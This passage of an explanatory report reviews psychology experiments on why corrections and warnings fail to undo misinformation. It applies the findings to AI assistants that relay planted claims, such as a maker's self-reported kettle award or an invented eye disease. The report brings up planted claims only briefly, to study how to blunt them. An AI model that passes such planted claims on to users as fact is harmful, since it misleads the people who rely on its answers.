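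Participants then answer some questions that test their memory of the story, such as what the damage cost, and others that require them to draw conclusions, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The researchers count the answers that blame the paint or the gas, such as "exploding gas cylinders" but not "electrical short circuit."

To interpret that count, researchers compare the three groups needed to calculate a protection share: people who read only the false cause, people who also read the correction, and people who never read about paint or gas. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the corrected group usually blames the paint and gas more often than the unexposed group, and in some studies as often as the group that read only the false cause, a pattern called the continued influence effect.

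The original effect was large. In Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, the corrected group mentioned the paint and gas 1.52 standard deviations more often than a comparison group that read from the start that the closet was empty. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the corrected group would have mentioned them more than about 94% of the comparison group did. This figure is rough because Johnson and Seifert's experiments averaged only about 49 participants each. Laurent and colleagues note that a later study with different texts and participants from other cultures found a weaker effect. Their own replication, with 44 French speakers, confirmed that the effect exists. They also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky as evidence that corrections don't completely cancel a false claim.

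### Warnings and alternative explanations

In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested whether warning people in advance would reduce the influence of misinformation. They had 125 psychology students read about a minibus accident. An early message described the passengers as elderly people on their way back to a nursing home, and in four of the five groups a later message withdrew this. The students then answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out. The researchers counted answers that relied on the passengers being old, such as "they were frail and weak".

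Before the story, one group read a general warning that the media don't always double-check facts before releasing them. A second group read a specific warning that described the continued influence effect and gave two examples. Another group read no warning, but its correction supplied an alternative, that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party.

| Material the group read | References to elderly passengers (average) | Protection share |
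|---|---|---|
| False claim, no correction | 5.06 | 0% |
| Correction | 4.04 | 20% |
| General warning, then correction | 3.36 | 34% |
| Specific warning, then correction | 2.12 | 58% |
| Correction with the alternative | 2.22 | 56% |

The shares are based on the assumption that people who never read about elderly passengers would make no references to them. In a second experiment, students who read from the start that the passengers were young hockey players made none, which supports this assumption. But students who knew nothing about the passengers might have guessed that some were frail, in which case the true shares would be somewhat higher.

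With only 25 students in each group, the drop after a plain correction could be due to chance, and so could the extra drop from the general warning. The specific warning and the alternative explanation each roughly halved the references that remained after a plain correction. In the second experiment, the 42 students who got both the specific warning and the alternative explanation averaged 1.04 references, compared with 4.64 for students who read the specific warning but no correction. That is a protection share of 78%, but 17 of the 42 still relied on the claim about elderly passengers at least once.

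The general warning resembles the notice "AI can make mistakes", and it helped the students little unless they also remembered the correction. The specific warning is hard to use in an AI assistant, because few users would read an explanation of memory research before each answer. Giving an alternative explanation is more practical, if the assistant can supply one.

Some students in the second experiment also said whether they had believed the correction. The seven who doubted it relied on the false claim about as often as the ten who accepted it, with averages of 1.29 and 1.30. The groups are tiny, but the result suggests that a reader can accept that a claim is false and still use it.

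### Why corrections fall short

Psychologists have two main explanations. According to the first, readers build a mental account of how an event unfolded, and the false claim becomes part of it. A correction that only removes the claim leaves a gap, and people prefer a complete account that is partly wrong to an accurate one with a gap. On this explanation, the hockey players helped because they filled the gap. It also fits an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which discredited information continued to influence people's conclusions if it supplied a cause for the event, but not if the text mentioned the same information in passing.

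The second explanation is that people remember both the claim and its correction, but the claim is easier to retrieve. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, whereas recalling the correction takes effort. If people fail to recall it, the claim goes unchallenged. On this view, delay and distraction should weaken corrections. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vaccination against misinformation* that both explanations could be true.

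The eye-tracking study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't settle the matter. In it, 74 students read 12 invented news stories, each in two parts. The first part gave a cause, for example that someone had lit a bushfire deliberately. The second part left that cause uncorrected, gave a different one (lightning), or gave the different one along with a reminder that investigators had first suspected arson.

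Students spent longer on the second part when it contained a correction, even after the researchers allowed for its length, so they were not skimming past the correction. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reliance on the original cause averaged 0.70 with no correction, 0.55 with the new cause alone and 0.49 with the new cause and the reminder. The reminder also helped them remember that the story had changed, which they mentioned in 53% of stories with a reminder and 32% of those without.

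If the effect came from difficulty fitting the correction into the story, people with better working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, should have resisted it better, but they didn't. Wong and colleagues count this as evidence against the first explanation, but their two working-memory tests gave inconsistent scores, which makes a real link hard to detect. The reminder result fits poorly with the second explanation, because if a claim keeps its influence by being familiar, repeating it in the correction should have increased that influence.

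An AI answer should state the reason for doubting a claim right beside the claim, as in "The kettle's maker reports a national safety award, but no safety body lists one," rather than rely on a general notice at the end.

### Warning before or after

In the minibus experiment, the warnings came before the false claim, and the specific one worked. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, by Tay and colleagues, used invented claims about fair trade and found that refuting a claim afterwards worked better than preparing people beforehand, though both reduced reliance on the claim.

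Buczel and colleagues tested inoculation, a more thorough preparation in which people read a warning together with sample misleading arguments and replies to them. Inoculated participants relied less on the false claim only if the later correction came from a source that was both trustworthy and expert. An assistant's doubts could therefore be less effective if users think it knows a great deal but don't fully trust it, although no source in the experiment was an AI.

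Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, tested a warning given after the misinformation. Their eyewitness memory task measured what people reported having seen, not how they reasoned. About 300 Polish adults watched four videos of surveillance missions, then heard another supposed agent describe the first one with some details wrong. Before the memory test, half of them read a warning that people's reports can contain mistakes and an instruction to rely on their own memory.

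The warning had no detectable effect when participants wrote down what they remembered or answered open questions. In the multiple-choice test, it cut the share of wholly new false details that participants accepted from about 25% to 16%. It did not reduce acceptance of false details that came from one of the other three missions, which participants had seen on a different occasion.

A planted claim that a user has seen only in an AI answer is more like the wholly new details, because the user has one source to discount and no memory of their own that seems to support it. Once the maker has also advertised the award on the box and in shops, the shopper has several memories of it, and a general warning is less likely to help them realize that they all come from one company.

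### Correcting a claim that readers have never met

In the warehouse experiment, people learn the false claim first and the correction later. If an assistant is the first to mention a planted claim, the user reads the claim and the doubt together. The warning itself could then spread the claim. Someone who had never heard of the Brindle award might read that it is doubtful, forget the doubt and remember the award.

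Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, advised people who write corrections to emphasise the facts and avoid repeating the myth. They were concerned about the familiarity backfire effect, in which a correction makes a false claim so familiar that people believe it more. The clearest demonstration came from an unpublished study of a flyer about flu vaccines. Half an hour after reading a list of myths and facts, many people remembered some of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who hadn't seen the flyer. But in a later study of similar flyers, a list of myths and facts corrected more misconceptions than a version that gave only facts.

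Two of the researchers behind the 2012 advice later tested it directly. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments with 1,718 American adults. The experiments used social media posts making 12 claims, six of them false, that almost nobody had heard before. Each fact-check repeated a claim, marked it "FALSE" with a red cross or "TRUE" with a green tick, and gave no reasons.

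Their second experiment, with 939 people, compared four kinds of exposure. Participants took the test either about a minute after reading or a week later. On scales from 0 to 10, they first rated their agreement with statements that would follow from the claim, as a measure of reasoning, and then their belief in the claim itself. The group that saw nothing took the test once, so its scores serve as the baseline for both times.

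| Seen before the test | Reasoning, same day | Reasoning, a week later | Belief, same day | Belief, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.01 | 5.01 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| False claim | 5.22 | 5.51 | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Claim marked "FALSE" | 3.65 | 4.99 | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| False claim, then the same claim marked "FALSE" | 3.49 | 4.98 | 1.92 | 3.82 |

On the same day, people who had seen only the fact-check did much better on reasoning and belief than people who had never seen the claim. A week later, that advantage was gone for reasoning and mostly gone for belief, but they still did no worse than the unexposed group, while people who had read the claim without a verdict did worse. The "FALSE" tag's protection share after a week was therefore about 104% for reasoning and 139% for belief. These shares are imprecise because the claim without a verdict raised scores by only 0.50 and 0.77 points.

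In the third experiment, some participants had to memorise a complicated pattern of dots while they read each fact-check. A week later, they scored 5.08 on reasoning, about the same as people who had seen nothing (5.11). Participants who memorised an easy pattern scored lower, at 4.74, so the correction still helped them. Distraction removed the correction's benefit but did not make it harmful, which is reassuring for people who read AI answers while distracted.

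Ecker and colleagues pooled the three experiments and found that their reasoning data were about nine times more likely if fact-checks had no effect on people new to the claim than if they had an effect. The belief ratings were less conclusive but leaned towards the fact-checks having helped. The researchers concluded that the advice never to repeat a false claim had been unwarranted, though they still recommend against repeating it more often than the correction requires.

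In the first of the three experiments, people who had seen only the fact-checks scored 5.40 on reasoning a week later, compared with 5.06 for people who had seen nothing. This small backfire effect didn't appear in their belief ratings, and it didn't recur in the larger second experiment or in the third.

The other exception comes from the warehouse story. Laurent and colleagues describe online experiments in which some people read only the correction, that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. These people blamed the paint and gas as often as people who had read the false report first. The correction may have given them the idea, but Laurent and colleagues point out that people may think of such causes for a warehouse fire without prompting.

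A correction may also do harm that these tests don't measure. Ecker and colleagues give the example of an official who denies any plans for a "carbon tax". Listeners may accept the denial but still begin to think of climate policy as a matter of taxes. Similarly, a shopper who learns that the Brindle kettle's award is doubtful may start to judge kettles by their awards.

### From a correction to a hedge

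The group that saw only the claim marked "FALSE" is the closest match to someone who reads a planted claim and a warning in the same AI answer, because the claim was new to them and came with the warning. The warehouse task is a poorer match because its readers have time to build the claim into a story before it is withdrawn. The "FALSE" group's results are therefore the best guide to the most a hedge could do. A clear "FALSE" brought people back to about where they would have been without the claim, at least after a week. "May" or "I'm not sure" is weaker, so a hedge alone will probably leave people somewhat worse off than if they had never seen the claim.

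The effect of the "FALSE" tag isn't a strict upper limit on what a source caveat can do, because the tag gave no reasons. Ecker and colleagues cite evidence that people remember a correction better when it includes details, so a well-written caveat might do better. But it would have to overcome the assistant having just repeated the claim, a problem the fact-checks didn't have.

The results for true claims in the same experiment give an idea of how much that matters. A week later, people rated their belief in these unfamiliar claims at 3.77 if they had never seen them, 4.43 if they had read them without a verdict and 5.71 if they had read them marked "TRUE". An assistant's plain answer is probably closer to a claim marked "TRUE" than to an anonymous post. If a hedge only cancelled that endorsement, belief would fall from 5.71 to 4.43, and the protection share would be (5.71 − 4.43) ÷ (5.71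 − 3.77), or 66%. The same calculation for reasoning gives 90%. These figures are rough because nobody in the experiment read a hedge, but they show how a hedge could remove most of the harm without giving people any reason to think the claim is false.

People also forgot the two tags at different rates. After a week, belief in claims marked "TRUE" was as high as on the first day, but most of the effect of "FALSE" had gone. Familiarity makes a claim easier to accept, which supports a "TRUE" tag and undermines a "FALSE" one. A hedge on a planted claim has the same disadvantage as the "FALSE" tag, while a plain assertion of the claim has the same advantage as the "TRUE" tag.

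If the user has already read the claim when the hedge appears, the conditions are the harder ones tested in the warehouse and minibus tasks. In the minibus experiment, a plain correction reduced the claim's influence by about 20%, and the best combination of measures reduced it by 78%. Buczel and colleagues also cite research in which repeating a correction helped only if people had seen the false claim several times. A single hedge may therefore not be enough for a claim that the maker keeps advertising.

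Garrett suspected that the humour flag worked because it explained where the claim came from, much as a source caveat does. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* found no benefit from such explanations. In its first experiment, 365 people read the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some read only that the report of flammable materials was false, and others also read that its source had lied or had made a mistake. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but there was no sign that either explanation increased the effect. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result.

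That finding may not apply to hedges, because the readers already knew that the report was false, so the explanation could add little. A hedge doesn't settle whether the claim is true, so someone who reads "the only page reporting this award belongs to the kettle's maker" has to judge that from the information about the source.

What a hedge needs to include also depends on whether the claim explains something that has happened to the reader. The Brindle award doesn't explain anything that has happened to the shopper, so it should be fairly easy to set aside. Bixonimania is more like the paint cans, because it gives someone with sore, pink eyelids a cause for their symptoms. If the assistant adds only that the disease may not exist, the reader has no other explanation for the symptoms, and the invented disease is still the easiest one to believe. The results with the hockey players suggest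 that the assistant should also name likelier causes, such as conjunctivitis or an allergy.
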